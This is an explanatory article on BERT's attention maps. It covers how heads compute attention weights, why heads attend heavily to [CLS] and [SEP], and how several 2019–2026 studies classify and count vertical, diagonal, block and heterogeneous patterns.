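# Recurring attention patterns in BERT and its heavy attention to delimiter tokens

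## What is an attention map in BERT, and what are its delimiter tokens?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers published in October 2018. It represents each token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) as a vector of numbers that depends on the rest of the passage. This dependence comes from BERT's many small units called attention heads. In each head, every token receives a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the passage. An attention map is the square table of those weights for one head and one passage.

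In 2019, researchers found that these tables fall into a few recurring shapes, such as vertical stripes and diagonals, and that a large share of the weight goes to tokens with little or no meaning. These delimiter tokens are the markers [CLS] and [SEP], which the input format adds to every passage, and in some studies also the period and the comma. One explanation is that attending to a delimiter lets a head do nothing. Judging this explanation requires knowing how BERT computes its weights and how much weight a token would get if a head weighted all tokens equally.

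### The model and its training

BERT is a stack of Transformer layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a neural network design, for machine translation. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described two sizes of the model. The best-known studies of its attention maps use the smaller one, BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. Between layers, each token is a vector of 768 numbers. Each head works in 64 dimensions, so the 12 heads in a layer together account for all 768.

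Layers are numbered from 1, next to the input, to 12, next to the output, and heads from 1 to 12 within each layer. "Head 8-10" means the tenth head of layer 8, a shorthand from *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). Not all papers count from 1. *Deconstructing BERT* (Vig, 2019) counts from 0, so its example "layer 2, head 0" is head 3-1 in this numbering. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) counts from 1 (it mentions a "head 12", and a count from 0 would end at 11). *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) counts layers and heads from 1 but the coordinates of vectors from 0.

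Google first trained BERT, in a stage called pre-training, on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, without human labels. It used two tasks. In one, masked language modelling, a program picks 15% of the tokens at random and the model has to predict them. The program replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a marker, [MASK], swaps 10% for a random token and leaves 10% unchanged. If it picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the sentence usually becomes "my dog is [MASK]" and occasionally "my dog is apple". The model can use the words on both sides of the chosen token because any token in BERT can attend to any other, whereas a token in GPT models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) illustrates the benefit with the phrase "I accessed the bank account", where a left-to-right model must interpret "bank" before it reaches "account".

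The other task is next sentence prediction, in which the model receives two spans of text and predicts whether the second followed the first in the original document, as it did half the time. For example, a sentence about a man going to the store could plausibly be followed by "He bought a gallon of milk", but not by a statement about penguins. The finished model was right 97–98% of the time. Devlin and colleagues use "sentence" to mean any continuous span of text, and the spans they trained on were typically much longer than one sentence.

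### What the input looks like

Vig gives a small example with the sentences "I went to the store." and "At the store, I bought fresh strawberries." BERT receives them as a single sequence of 19 tokens:

| Segment | Tokens |
|---|---|
| A | [CLS] i went to the store . [SEP] |
| B | at the store , i bought fresh straw ##berries . [SEP] |

This version of BERT ignores capitalization. Its vocabulary has about 30,000 entries but doesn't include "strawberries", so the tokenizer splits the word into two pieces. The ## marks a piece that continues a word. Each token starts as the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token, its position and its segment (A or B).

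[CLS], short for "classification", always comes first. The model uses its vector at the end of layer 12 to make predictions about the whole input, such as whether segment B really followed segment A. [SEP], the separator, closes each segment, so a two-sentence input has two and a one-sentence input has one. [SEP] is partly redundant, since the segment vectors also mark the boundary.

Clark and colleagues point out that [CLS] and [SEP] are present in every input and are never masked. Pre-training makes its predictions from the chosen word positions and from [CLS], so the final vector at [SEP] is never used to make a prediction. The period and the comma are ordinary tokens that can be masked, and they resemble the markers mainly because they appear so often. In the Wikipedia text that Clark and colleagues used, only "the" is comparably common.

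### Fine-tuning and the GLUE tasks

Fine-tuning adapts a pre-trained BERT to one task by training it further on labelled data for that task. Devlin and colleagues add a single output layer and then adjust all the model's parameters, including those of the attention heads, so the attention maps can change.

The usual tasks come from GLUE, a collection of nine English language tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on seven of them, three of which concern inference. In inference, one sentence "entails" another if the truth of the first is grounds for accepting the second.

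| Task | Input | What the model decides | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | one sentence from a film review | positive or negative | 67,000 |
| MRPC | two sentences from the news | same meaning or not | 3,700 |
| QQP | two questions from the website Quora | same meaning or not | 364,000 |
| STS-B | two sentences | similarity, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 |
| MNLI | two sentences | first entails second, contradicts it, or neither | 393,000 |
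| QNLI | a question and a Wikipedia sentence | whether the sentence holds the answer | 105,000 |
| RTE | two sentences | whether the first entails the second | 2,500 |

SST-2 is the odd one out, with one sentence and therefore one [SEP].

### How a head computes its map

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the vectors of the $n$ tokens as they enter a layer. A head turns each of them into three shorter vectors of 64 numbers, by means of learned matrices $W$ and learned offsets $b$. In the notation of Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, with minor changes:

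$$q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K + b_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V + b_V$$

These are the query, key and value vectors. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ together fix how much $i$ attends to $j$. The value vector is what $j$ then supplies. To get from queries and keys to weights, the head takes the dot product of the two vectors (multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up), divides by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, and puts the resulting scores through a function called the softmax:

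$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(s_{il})}$$

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives token $j$. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of all the value vectors:

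$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The attention map is the table of all the $\alpha_{ij}$, with a row for each attending token and a column for each attended token. Kovaleva and colleagues print it as a grid with darker cells for larger weights, so a token that every token attends to appears as a vertical stripe. Vig (2019), in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, draws the same weights as lines between two columns of words. For the strawberry example, BERT-base produces 144 maps, each 19 by 19.

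The 12 heads of a layer work side by side. A further matrix $W_O$ for each head brings its output back to 768 numbers, and the layer adds the 12 results to the vector that came in. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, write out the whole step, which in the present symbols is

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}\Big(x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{12} o_i^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}\Big)$$

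The lone $x_i$ is the residual connection, which carries the old vector forward so that attention only adds to it. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the sum to a standard mean and spread and then applies a learned scale and shift. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, so tokens exchange information only through attention.

The residual term is usually larger. Kobayashi and colleagues split $\tilde{x}_i$ into the part that comes from other tokens and the part that comes from token $i$ itself, and compared their lengths. In BERT-base, the part from other tokens averaged about 19% of the total. An estimate based only on the attention weights, ignoring the residual connection, would have been 97%.

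### A small map with numbers

Take an invented head and the five-token input [CLS] the cat sat [SEP]. Its map might be:

| Attending token | [CLS] | the | cat | sat | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| cat | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| sat | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| [SEP] | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

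The row for "sat" comes from five scores, say 0, 0, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.48. Their exponentials are roughly 1, 1, 4, 2 and 12, which add up to 20. Dividing each exponential by 20 gives the weights in the table.

Suppose that value vectors have two coordinates instead of 64, and that they are (2, 0) for [CLS], (0, 2) for "the", (4, 1) for "cat", (1, 3) for "sat" and (0.1, 0.1) for [SEP]. Then the head's output for "sat" is

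$$0.05\,(2,0) + 0.05\,(0,2) + 0.20\,(4,1) + 0.10\,(1,3) + 0.60\,(0.1,0.1) = (1.06,\ 0.66)$$

If the vector for "sat" was (5, −2) before, and if $W_O$ changes nothing, the residual addition makes it (6.06, −1.34), prior to normalisation.

In this row, [SEP] has three times the weight of "cat" but contributes only (0.06, 0.06) to the output, while "cat" contributes (0.80, 0.20). If [SEP] had the value vector (4, 1), the output would be (3.40, 1.20), but the map would be the same. A word's contribution depends on both its attention weight and its value vector, and the map shows only the weights. Clark and colleagues write that an attention weight has a clear meaning, which is how much a word counts in computing the next vector of the current word. That is right about the weighting but leaves out the effect of the value vector. In *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of research on BERT, Rogers,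 Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) report an ongoing dispute over how far attention weights explain anything, and add that single heads give an incomplete picture of a network with many layers.

The column labels in an attention map are also easy to misread, because from layer 2 onward the vectors in the "cat" and [SEP] columns already include information from neighbouring tokens.

### Every row sums to 1

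Each row of the table adds up to 1 because the softmax divides by the row's total. Column totals vary; the [SEP] column adds up to 2.10 and the "the" column to 0.45. A token can therefore receive a lot of attention or very little, even though every token gives out the same total amount.

Adding the same constant $c$ to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, because the factor $\exp(c)$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Five scores of −10 produce the same weights as five scores of +10, namely 0.2 each. So a head's weights cannot indicate that nothing in the passage is relevant to "sat". Lowering one score only moves weight to the other tokens. Bondarenko and colleagues note that even a single weight cannot be exactly zero, since that would require an infinite gap between two scores.

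A head's output can still be close to zero if the tokens that hold most of the weight have small value vectors, as [SEP] does in the example, or if larger value vectors happen to cancel. If "sat" put all of its weight on [SEP], it would receive (0.1, 0.1) and barely change. The idea that heads use [SEP] as a "no-op" relies on this possibility. Clark and colleagues took the term from computing, where it means an instruction that does nothing.

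Spreading the weight evenly instead gives "sat" the plain average of the five value vectors, (1.42, 1.22), which is a bigger change than the original row made. Kovaleva and colleagues do this in experiments to "disable" a head, setting every weight to $1/L$, where $L$ is the length of the input. The head loses its learned attention pattern but still adds something to every token.

### The even share as a baseline

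The even map is also the baseline for judging whether a token gets a lot of attention. In an input of $n$ tokens, each token's even share is $1/n$. Clark and colleagues used Wikipedia passages that were mostly 128 tokens long, so one token's even share is 1/128, or about 0.8%, and the two [SEP] tokens together would get 1/64, or about 1.6%.

GLUE inputs are much shorter, so the even share of [SEP] is larger. In the samples that Kobayashi and colleagues drew for their 2021 paper, SST-2 inputs averaged 25 tokens and MNLI inputs 39. The even share is about 4% for SST-2, which has one [SEP] per input, and 5% for MNLI, which has two. A head that gives [SEP] 40% of its attention is at some 26 times the even share in a 128-token passage, but only about 8 times in an average MNLI pair. Counting punctuation as delimiters raises the baseline again. In the strawberry example, 6 of the 19 tokens are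 delimiters once the two periods and the comma are included, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give them 32% of it.

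## Which patterns recur in BERT's attention maps, and how does a head produce them?

Three heavily overlapping lists of BERT's attention patterns appeared in 2019. All three include attention to a neighbouring token and to the delimiters, and they differ mostly in how they classify the remaining patterns.

### The published lists

Vig published the first list in February 2019, after running pre-trained BERT-base on various inputs and looking at the weights of one head and one input at a time. It has six patterns, which Vig illustrated with the strawberry sentences:

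- Next word. In head 3-1, virtually all the attention of "i" goes to "went".
- Previous word. Most of the attention of "went" goes back to "i".
- Identical or related words. The first "store" attends mostly to itself and to the second "store".
- Identical or related words in the other sentence. The second "store" attends mostly to the first.
- Words that help to predict the attending word. "straw" and "##berries" attend mostly to each other.
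- Delimiters. Most of the attention goes to the two [SEP] tokens.

Vig compared such pictures to Rorschach tests, in which viewers' expectations influence what they see, and called the interpretations preliminary. This warning matters less for the next-word pattern, which is nearly all-or-nothing, than for attention to related words, which spreads over many tokens. In the "straw" example, [CLS] also gets much of the attention, so another viewer might have classified that head as one that attends to delimiters. In March 2019, Vig's *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2* added a seventh pattern, in which a token spreads its attention fairly evenly over its own sentence.

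In June, Clark and colleagues averaged attention over 1,000 Wikipedia passages instead of relying on inspection. They measured how much each of the 144 heads attends to neighbouring tokens and to delimiters, and how widely it spreads its attention. They also looked for heads that follow grammatical relations. One head can score high on several of these measures.

In August, Kovaleva and colleagues went back to looking at maps, citing Vig's article as a precedent, and defined five classes: vertical, diagonal, vertical+diagonal, block and heterogeneous. They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The heterogeneous class includes any map that doesn't fit the other four, so the five classes cover every map.

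A fourth scheme comes from *How Far Does BERT Look At* (Guan, Leng and Li, 2020), which used k-means clustering to sort the 384 heads of BERT-large into four groups without hand labels. The paper described each head by 21 numbers: its average attention to the token itself, to [CLS], [SEP], commas and periods, and to tokens in 16 distance bands.

| What the map looks like | Vig | Clark and colleagues | Kovaleva and colleagues | Guan and colleagues |
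|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark columns | delimiters | attention to delimiters | vertical | vertical |
| A line beside the main diagonal | next word, previous word | next token, previous token | diagonal | diagonal |
| A line and columns together | – | – | vertical+diagonal | diagonal |
| Evenly shaded areas | own sentence (added in March) | broad attention | block | dense |
| Evenly shaded areas with columns | – | – | – | dense&vertical |
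| Scattered cells that change with the input | the three related-word patterns | grammatical heads | heterogeneous | – |

The matches are approximate because they rest on the written descriptions. The schemes also classify different things. Kovaleva and colleagues classify single attention maps, so a head can be diagonal on one input and heterogeneous on the next. Both Clark and colleagues and Guan and colleagues average each head over many inputs.

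### Vertical maps

In a vertical map, nearly every row has its weight in the same one or two columns. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that this pattern comes from pre-training, not the task. They had first suspected that the columns might mark words that matter for the task, so they added up each head's attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words, before and after fine-tuning. A few heads gained attention to such words (negation on QNLI, for example), but the amounts were negligible compared with those for [CLS] and [SEP].

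They also state, without testing it, that attention to the special tokens is important for reasoning across sentences. Vig similarly guessed that [SEP] might pass information about a whole sentence to its words. Both ideas differ from Clark and colleagues' no-op idea.

Guan and colleagues tested a BERT-large that others had fine-tuned for SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. When they set all the attention weights in the vertical heads to zero, which removes those heads' output, accuracy fell only from 82.85% to 81.42%. When they gave the same heads equal weights instead, it fell to 53.17%. Replacing the heads' output with an average of all the value vectors was therefore much more harmful than removing it. That is roughly what one would expect if attention to delimiters keeps a head's output small. The result doesn't extend to every head with stripes, since removing the dense&vertical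 group, which mixes stripes with broad attention, lowered accuracy by 9.5 points.

Maps with both columns and a diagonal are hard to classify. Vig's previous-word head gives some attention to [SEP], and even in the next-word head, [SEP] attends mostly to [CLS]. Kovaleva and colleagues put such mixtures in a separate class but give no threshold for how strong the second element must be. The clustering by Guan and colleagues has no mixed class, because their diagonal heads typically have a few stripes as well.

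### Diagonal maps

Attention to the next token appears as a line one cell to the right of the main diagonal, and attention to the previous token as a line one cell to the left. Clark and colleagues found four heads that on average put over 50% of their attention on the previous token, one each in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8. Five heads put over 50% on the next token: two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6. Most heads put little on the current token, so the main diagonal is usually faint.

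Kovaleva and colleagues attribute diagonals to pre-training on language modelling, where a word's neighbours help predict it. Vig compares them to recurrent neural networks, an older design that updates its state one word at a time. BERT seems to need diagonals, since accuracy dropped to 4.59% when Guan and colleagues removed the diagonal heads from their question-answering model.

A diagonal can easily pass for grammar, because words that stand next to each other are often grammatically linked. Clark and colleagues allowed for this when they tested heads on newspaper sentences with hand-marked grammar. They compared each head with the best rule of the form "always pick the word at this offset":

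| Relation | Illustration | Best head | Accuracy of head | Accuracy of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| particle to its verb | "up" to "give" in "give up" | 6-7 | 99.1% | 91.4% (previous word) |
| noun modifier to its noun | "bus" to "driver" in "bus driver" | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% (next word) |
| determiner to its noun | "the" to "store" in "the store" | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% (next word) |
| direct object to its verb | "strawberries" to "bought" in "bought fresh strawberries" | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% (two words back) |

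Always picking the previous word gets 91.4% accuracy on particles, so the attention head's 99.1% is weak evidence that it tracks grammar. For noun modifiers, a fixed-offset rule does practically as well as the head. The determiner and direct-object heads beat their fixed-offset rules by over 40 points, so a fixed offset cannot explain their accuracy.

Kovaleva and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for heads that link verbs to subjects and nouns to pronouns. The candidate heads had diagonal maps, so the researchers could not tell whether these heads tracked the grammatical relation or just attended to adjacent tokens. They suggested studying languages that put the verb last or have free word order. English may show fewer patterns than other languages because its subjects and verbs tend to be adjacent.

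### Block maps and broad attention

Kovaleva and colleagues' paper defines a block map as one where each token in a two-sentence input attends within its own sentence, which produces two shaded squares along the main diagonal. Their blog post about the study, republished on TOPBOTS, instead describes "more-or-less uniform attention to all tokens in a sequence". The definitions differ for a sentence pair, because uniform attention to all tokens leaves no boundary between the sentences. They agree for a single film review from SST-2, where one square fills the whole map.

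The paper is also inconsistent about which maps might carry information about meaning and grammar. A caption lists both block and heterogeneous maps as candidates, but the main text lists only heterogeneous ones. Head 1-1, the clearest example of a block map, probably carries little of either kind of information. Vig describes its output as close to a "bag of words", an average of the sentence's words that ignores their order.

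Clark and colleagues measured breadth with entropy, which for a token $i$ is

$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

The entropy is 0 if a token puts all its attention on one token and $\ln n$ if it spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens, so the maximum for a 128-token passage is 4.85 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Some heads, mostly in the low layers and especially the first, have high entropies and typically give at most 10% of their attention to any single word. Their attention is broad but not uniform, since 10% is almost 13 times the even share.

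They also computed the entropy of attention from [CLS] alone. In most layers it is close to the average for all tokens, but in layer 12 it is 3.89 nats, equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 49 tokens. They say this makes sense because next sentence prediction uses the final [CLS] vector.

In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) found maps that are hard to place in this scheme. They gave BERT sentence pairs from an inference task and found heads in some later layers that attend most to the start, middle and end of the text. Otherwise, tokens in these heads attend mostly within their own sentence. The authors suggest that the heads locate the midpoint and so tell the sentences apart. But [CLS] and the two [SEP] tokens also stand at these three positions, so such a map is both vertical and block.

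### Heterogeneous maps

Heterogeneous maps vary with the input and have no fixed shape. Kovaleva and colleagues expected these maps to be the ones that reflect the structure of language, if any do, and they treated the size of this class as an upper limit on how many maps reflect it.

They tested one kind of structure directly, using 473 short sentences from FrameNet, a database that marks which words play a role in the event or state that another word describes. They left out sentences in which the linked words were adjacent, to keep diagonal patterns from interfering. Two of the 144 heads stood out for attending to these links. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, both give "he" a high weight when "agitated" is the attending token. But the average weight on such links was only about 0.2, and disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any of the GLUE tasks, so a head can evidently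 follow a meaningful relation that the fine-tuned model doesn't need.

Because this class holds every map that doesn't fit the other four, it can include maps with an obvious regularity. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, shows one such head (4-1 in the numbering used here), whose tokens attend mainly to the other sentence, producing a cross-hatch shape. Kovaleva and colleagues report that their models for STS-B and RTE rely on heads 4-1 and 2-12. On random inputs, both heads had high weights for words that occur in both sentences. Comparing two sentences word by word is a sensible way to judge whether they mean the same, so this pattern, found by eye, has a plausible use.

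### Heads in the same layer resemble each other

To find out whether heads form natural groups, Clark and colleagues computed a distance between every pair of heads. For each token they compared the two heads' rows of weights, $P$ and $Q$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \ln\frac{Q_j}{M_j}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

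This is 0 if the rows are identical and $\ln 2$, or 0.69, if they have no tokens in common. Summing over all the tokens in the data gives the distance between the heads. Multidimensional scaling then placed the 144 heads on a flat chart so that the distances between them match the computed ones as closely as possible.

The chart has several clear clusters, many of which correspond to behaviours such as attending to [SEP] or to the next token. Heads from the same layer also tend to lie close together. This surprised Clark and colleagues, because earlier work on translation had improved a model by encouraging its heads to differ. They suggest the cause may be dropout, a training technique that sets some attention weights to zero at random. This presumably makes it useful to have more than one head doing the same job.

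Shared attention to delimiters could account for part of the similarity. Suppose two heads each give [SEP] 80% of a token's attention, and one gives the remaining 20% to the verb while the other gives it to the subject. Their divergence is only 0.14, a fifth of the maximum, even though they attend to different content words. In layers where many heads attend mostly to [SEP], the distance between those heads would be small even if they used the rest of their attention very differently.

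### How queries and keys make a pattern

All these shapes come from the dot products of queries and keys. Vig extended the visualization tool to show the 64 products summed in each dot product, and looked at how three patterns arise.

Two of these patterns depend on only a few coordinates of the query and key vectors. In head 8-4, which attends mostly to [SEP], the key vectors of both [SEP] tokens have a few large values and are otherwise close to zero. The queries of the other tokens match those values on the same coordinates, so every token gets a high score with [SEP]. In head 1-1, the within-sentence head, two to four coordinates dominate. On these coordinates, the query and key tend to have the same sign if they come from the same sentence and opposite signs otherwise. A head in the first layer can tell the sentences apart because each input vector includes a segment vector.

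The next-word pattern of head 3-1 is harder to produce. The products are positive on most of the 64 coordinates for the adjacent words "the" and "store", but a mix of positive and negative for "the" and any other word. The coordinates that matter also change from one position to another. Vig attributes this to the head having to match each position with exactly one other out of a possible 512, the longest input that BERT accepts. The position information comes from learned vectors, one for each of the 512 positions.

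To see where position enters the score, write a token's input vector as a word vector $w$ plus a position vector $p$, leaving out the segment vectors, the offsets $b$ and normalisation. With $M = W_Q W_K^{\top}$, the dot product in the first layer is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = w_i M w_j^{\top} + w_i M p_j^{\top} + p_i M w_j^{\top} + p_i M p_j^{\top}$$

*Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (2020) examined these four terms in a pre-trained BERT and found no strong correlation between words and absolute positions, which the two middle terms relate. A diagonal that appears regardless of the words must therefore come mainly from the last term, which has to be largest when $j = i+1$ (for the next token) or $j = i-1$ (for the previous one).

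A toy example with two coordinates shows that this is possible. The position vectors lie on the unit circle, 30° apart, with position 4 at 120° and position 5 at 150°. $W_Q$ rotates each vector by 30° and multiplies its length by 40, while $W_K$ leaves it unchanged. The query from position 4 then points to 150°, the same direction as the key from position 5. The score between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ is $40\cos(30° \times (j-i-1))$. This is 40 for the next token, 34.6 for the current token and the one two places ahead, and 20 for the previous token. After the softmax, the next token has about 99% of the weight.

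The toy head fails on longer inputs because positions 12 apart share the same point on the circle. Fitting all 512 positions on one circle would put neighboring positions 0.7° apart, and the head would have to scale up its queries by a factor of about 70,000 to be equally selective. Using many coordinates avoids this, which fits Vig's observation that head 3-1 uses most of its 64 coordinates.

BERT learns its position vectors, which don't have to lie on circles. In *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2021) checked how regular such vectors are by taking the dot product of every pair. If the dot product depends only on the distance between two positions, every diagonal of the resulting table is constant. They found this structure clearly in newer relatives of BERT and less clearly in BERT itself, whose table has irregularities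 beyond position 128. They attribute these irregularities to too little training on long inputs.

Wennberg and Henter also isolated the effect of position on whole heads, though only in ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT whose layers share their parameters. They replaced every word vector with the average word vector, so that tokens differed only in position. Several first-layer heads still favoured tokens a short distance away, to about the same extent anywhere in the text. In BERT, position probably becomes harder to use in higher layers. Wennberg and Henter cite a finding by Lin and colleagues (2019) that word-order information in BERT fades from layer 4 onward. Six of the nine neighbour heads that Clark and colleagues found are in layers 1 to 4, but the other three, in layers 6, 7 and 8, show that enough of this information remains for some heads to attend to neighbouring tokens.

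Yeh and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of each BERT head for 200 sentences, arranged so that a query and a key with a high dot product tend to lie close together. For some next-token heads, the points form a spiral, with the first positions on the outside and later ones further in. For others, they form many small clumps, which often indicate an even tighter link to one neighbour. For heads in which tokens attend to themselves and to other copies of the same word, the points cluster by meaning. The shapes are highly consistent across different sets of text, which partly addresses Vig's worry about reading too much into single examples.

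### Rotary position encoding and the 2026 theory

Many newer language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead of position vectors. Inside each head, RoPE groups the coordinates of the queries and keys into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair $m$ has its own speed $\theta_m$. The turns partly cancel in the dot product, so that position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens:

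$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \|q_i^{(m)}\|\,\|k_j^{(m)}\| \cos\!\big(\phi_{ij}^{(m)} + (j-i)\,\theta_m\big)$$

Here $\phi_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the angle between the two pairs before rotation, and the formula omits the division by a constant. RoPE in effect builds the toy example's circles into the model, whereas BERT has to learn something that serves the same purpose.

In *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the rows of an attention map as a time series, because the models they study generate text one token at a time and each new token adds a row. In their theory, when the query changes sharply from one token to the next, attention jumps too and the map looks random. A slowly changing query produces a stable pattern, and the keys and RoPE determine which one.

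For a diagonal, both queries and keys must change slowly. Moving one step down and one step right in the map keeps the distance $j-i$ the same, so RoPE contributes the same turn as before. The score can then change only as much as the query and key do. If neither changes by more than $\varepsilon$, then

$$|s_{i+1,\,j+1} - s_{ij}| \le C\varepsilon$$

for some constant $C$, and a high score continues down the diagonal. For a vertical stripe, the query must change slowly and the largest contribution must come from a pair that turns slowly. The score with a given key then stays high as the distance grows. In one striped head that they analysed, a single slow pair accounted for about 51% of the total.

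The theory also predicts that if one fast-turning pair dominates, several parallel diagonals will appear, spaced $2\pi/\theta_m$ tokens apart. With Qwen2.5's settings, a dominant pair at index 5 would give a line about every 18 tokens. When Yang and colleagues manually moved a real head's dominant pair to faster positions, parallel lines appeared.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, start from a stronger condition. In the diagonal heads they studied, queries are nearly identical across tokens before RoPE turns them, as are keys, so RoPE produces almost all the variation in the scores. This would explain why the diagonals persist when the prompt is random text. Cheng and colleagues find that pairs that turn at fast or medium speeds form the diagonals, but Yang and colleagues show a diagonal head whose dominant pair turns extremely slowly.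 Cheng and colleagues also report diagonals at offsets of more than 500 tokens, whereas Yeh and colleagues saw no offsets above 2 or 3 in the models they explored, which included BERT.

Much of this cannot apply to BERT. BERT does not rotate its queries and keys, so it has no counterpart to the rotation speeds, the slowly rotating pair behind vertical stripes, or the spacing of parallel diagonals. It also processes the whole input at once, so the rows of its attention maps are not steps in time, although one can still compare neighbouring rows.

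Without rotation, the score $q \cdot k_j$ doesn't depend on the attending token if every token has the same query $q$. Every row of the map is then the same, so any concentrated pattern is vertical. A BERT head can produce a diagonal only if its queries change with position, as they do in head 3-1.

Vig describes a head in GPT-2, which also lacks RoPE, that attends most to nearby tokens and less to distant ones, even though its queries are nearly identical for every token except the first. This happens because GPT-2 tokens cannot attend to later ones. If scores rise steadily along the passage, each token gives most weight to the latest tokens it can attend to, which are its neighbours. In BERT, the same queries and keys would make every token attend most to the end of the passage.

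Yang and colleagues tested their theory on Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, but one of their experiments comes close to the situation in BERT, which does not use RoPE. When they switched off RoPE in a single head with a clean diagonal, a rough, broken diagonal remained, with vertical streaks across it. Similarity between nearby queries and keys can therefore favour neighbours even without rotation, though the model had learned those queries and keys with RoPE on. Their explanation of vertical maps applies most directly to BERT. Similar queries give similar rows in any head that uses dot products, and in head 8-4 the tokens' queries are alike on just the few coordinates that match [SEP].

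## How are the maps sorted into types, and how common is each type?

Estimates of how common each pattern is depend heavily on the rule for assigning labels. In one study, people labeled a sample of BERT's attention maps by eye, and 30% were vertical. Another study used a formula that compares attention weights with the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly, and counted 73% of BERT's heads as delimiter heads.

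### Sorting maps as pictures

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled roughly 400 maps by hand. The maps came from BERT models that were fine-tuned on several GLUE tasks and run on random examples from those tasks. About 120 of the maps (30%) were vertical, which leaves an average of about 70 for each of the other four classes.

They then trained a convolutional neural network on these labels. Such networks are common in image recognition and slide small filters over a picture to pick up local features such as lines and edges. This one had eight convolutional layers and took an attention map as its picture. Its F1 score was 0.86. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of maps given a label that deserve it, with recall $R$, the share of maps deserving a label that get it:

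$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If precision and recall are both 0.86, about one label in seven is wrong. The true error rate may be higher, because Kovaleva and colleagues report the score for "the annotated dataset" and don't mention holding back any maps for testing. They also report a single score for all five classes, which could hide a poor result on a rare class.

Finally, they ran the network on up to 1,000 validation examples per task, or up to 144,000 maps. The share of maps classed as heterogeneous ranged from 32% on MRPC to 61% on QQP. Both tasks ask whether two texts have the same meaning, so the gap can't be due to the type of task.

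Exact figures for all five classes come from a replication. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, used the original code and the original trained network, but fine-tuned their own BERT models. Their main interest was a modified form of attention. These are their results for ordinary attention, in percent:

| Task | Vertical | Vertical+diagonal | Diagonal | Block | Heterogeneous |
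|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 27.9 | 15.2 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 45.1 |
| MRPC | 31.8 | 14.9 | 10.2 | 3.4 | 39.8 |
| QNLI | 27.9 | 15.2 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 45.1 |
| STS-B | 35.5 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 50.4 |
| SST-2 | 17.6 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 38.5 | 37.8 |

The QNLI row is doubtful, and a copying error seems likely. Four of its five figures are identical to those for RTE, and the row adds up to 100.3%, which is more than rounding can explain.

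On MRPC, Sun and Marasović found a heterogeneous share almost 8 percentage points higher than in the original study, although both studies used the same network to sort the maps. Sun and Marasović fine-tuned with a smaller batch size and used test examples instead of validation examples. If such changes can move a share that much, small differences between tasks probably mean little.

In their blog post on TOPBOTS, Kovaleva and colleagues write that at least a third of BERT's heads simply attend to [SEP] and [CLS]. In the replication, the two classes with columns make up 37% to 47% of the maps on the sentence-pair tasks, which is consistent with that claim, but under 18% on SST-2.

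### Why the heterogeneous share is an upper bound

Kovaleva and colleagues emphasise that the share of heterogeneous maps is only an upper bound on the share of heads that could capture meaningful structure beyond adjacency and separators. A heterogeneous map might follow a grammatical relation, but it might also link repeated words or serve no useful purpose.

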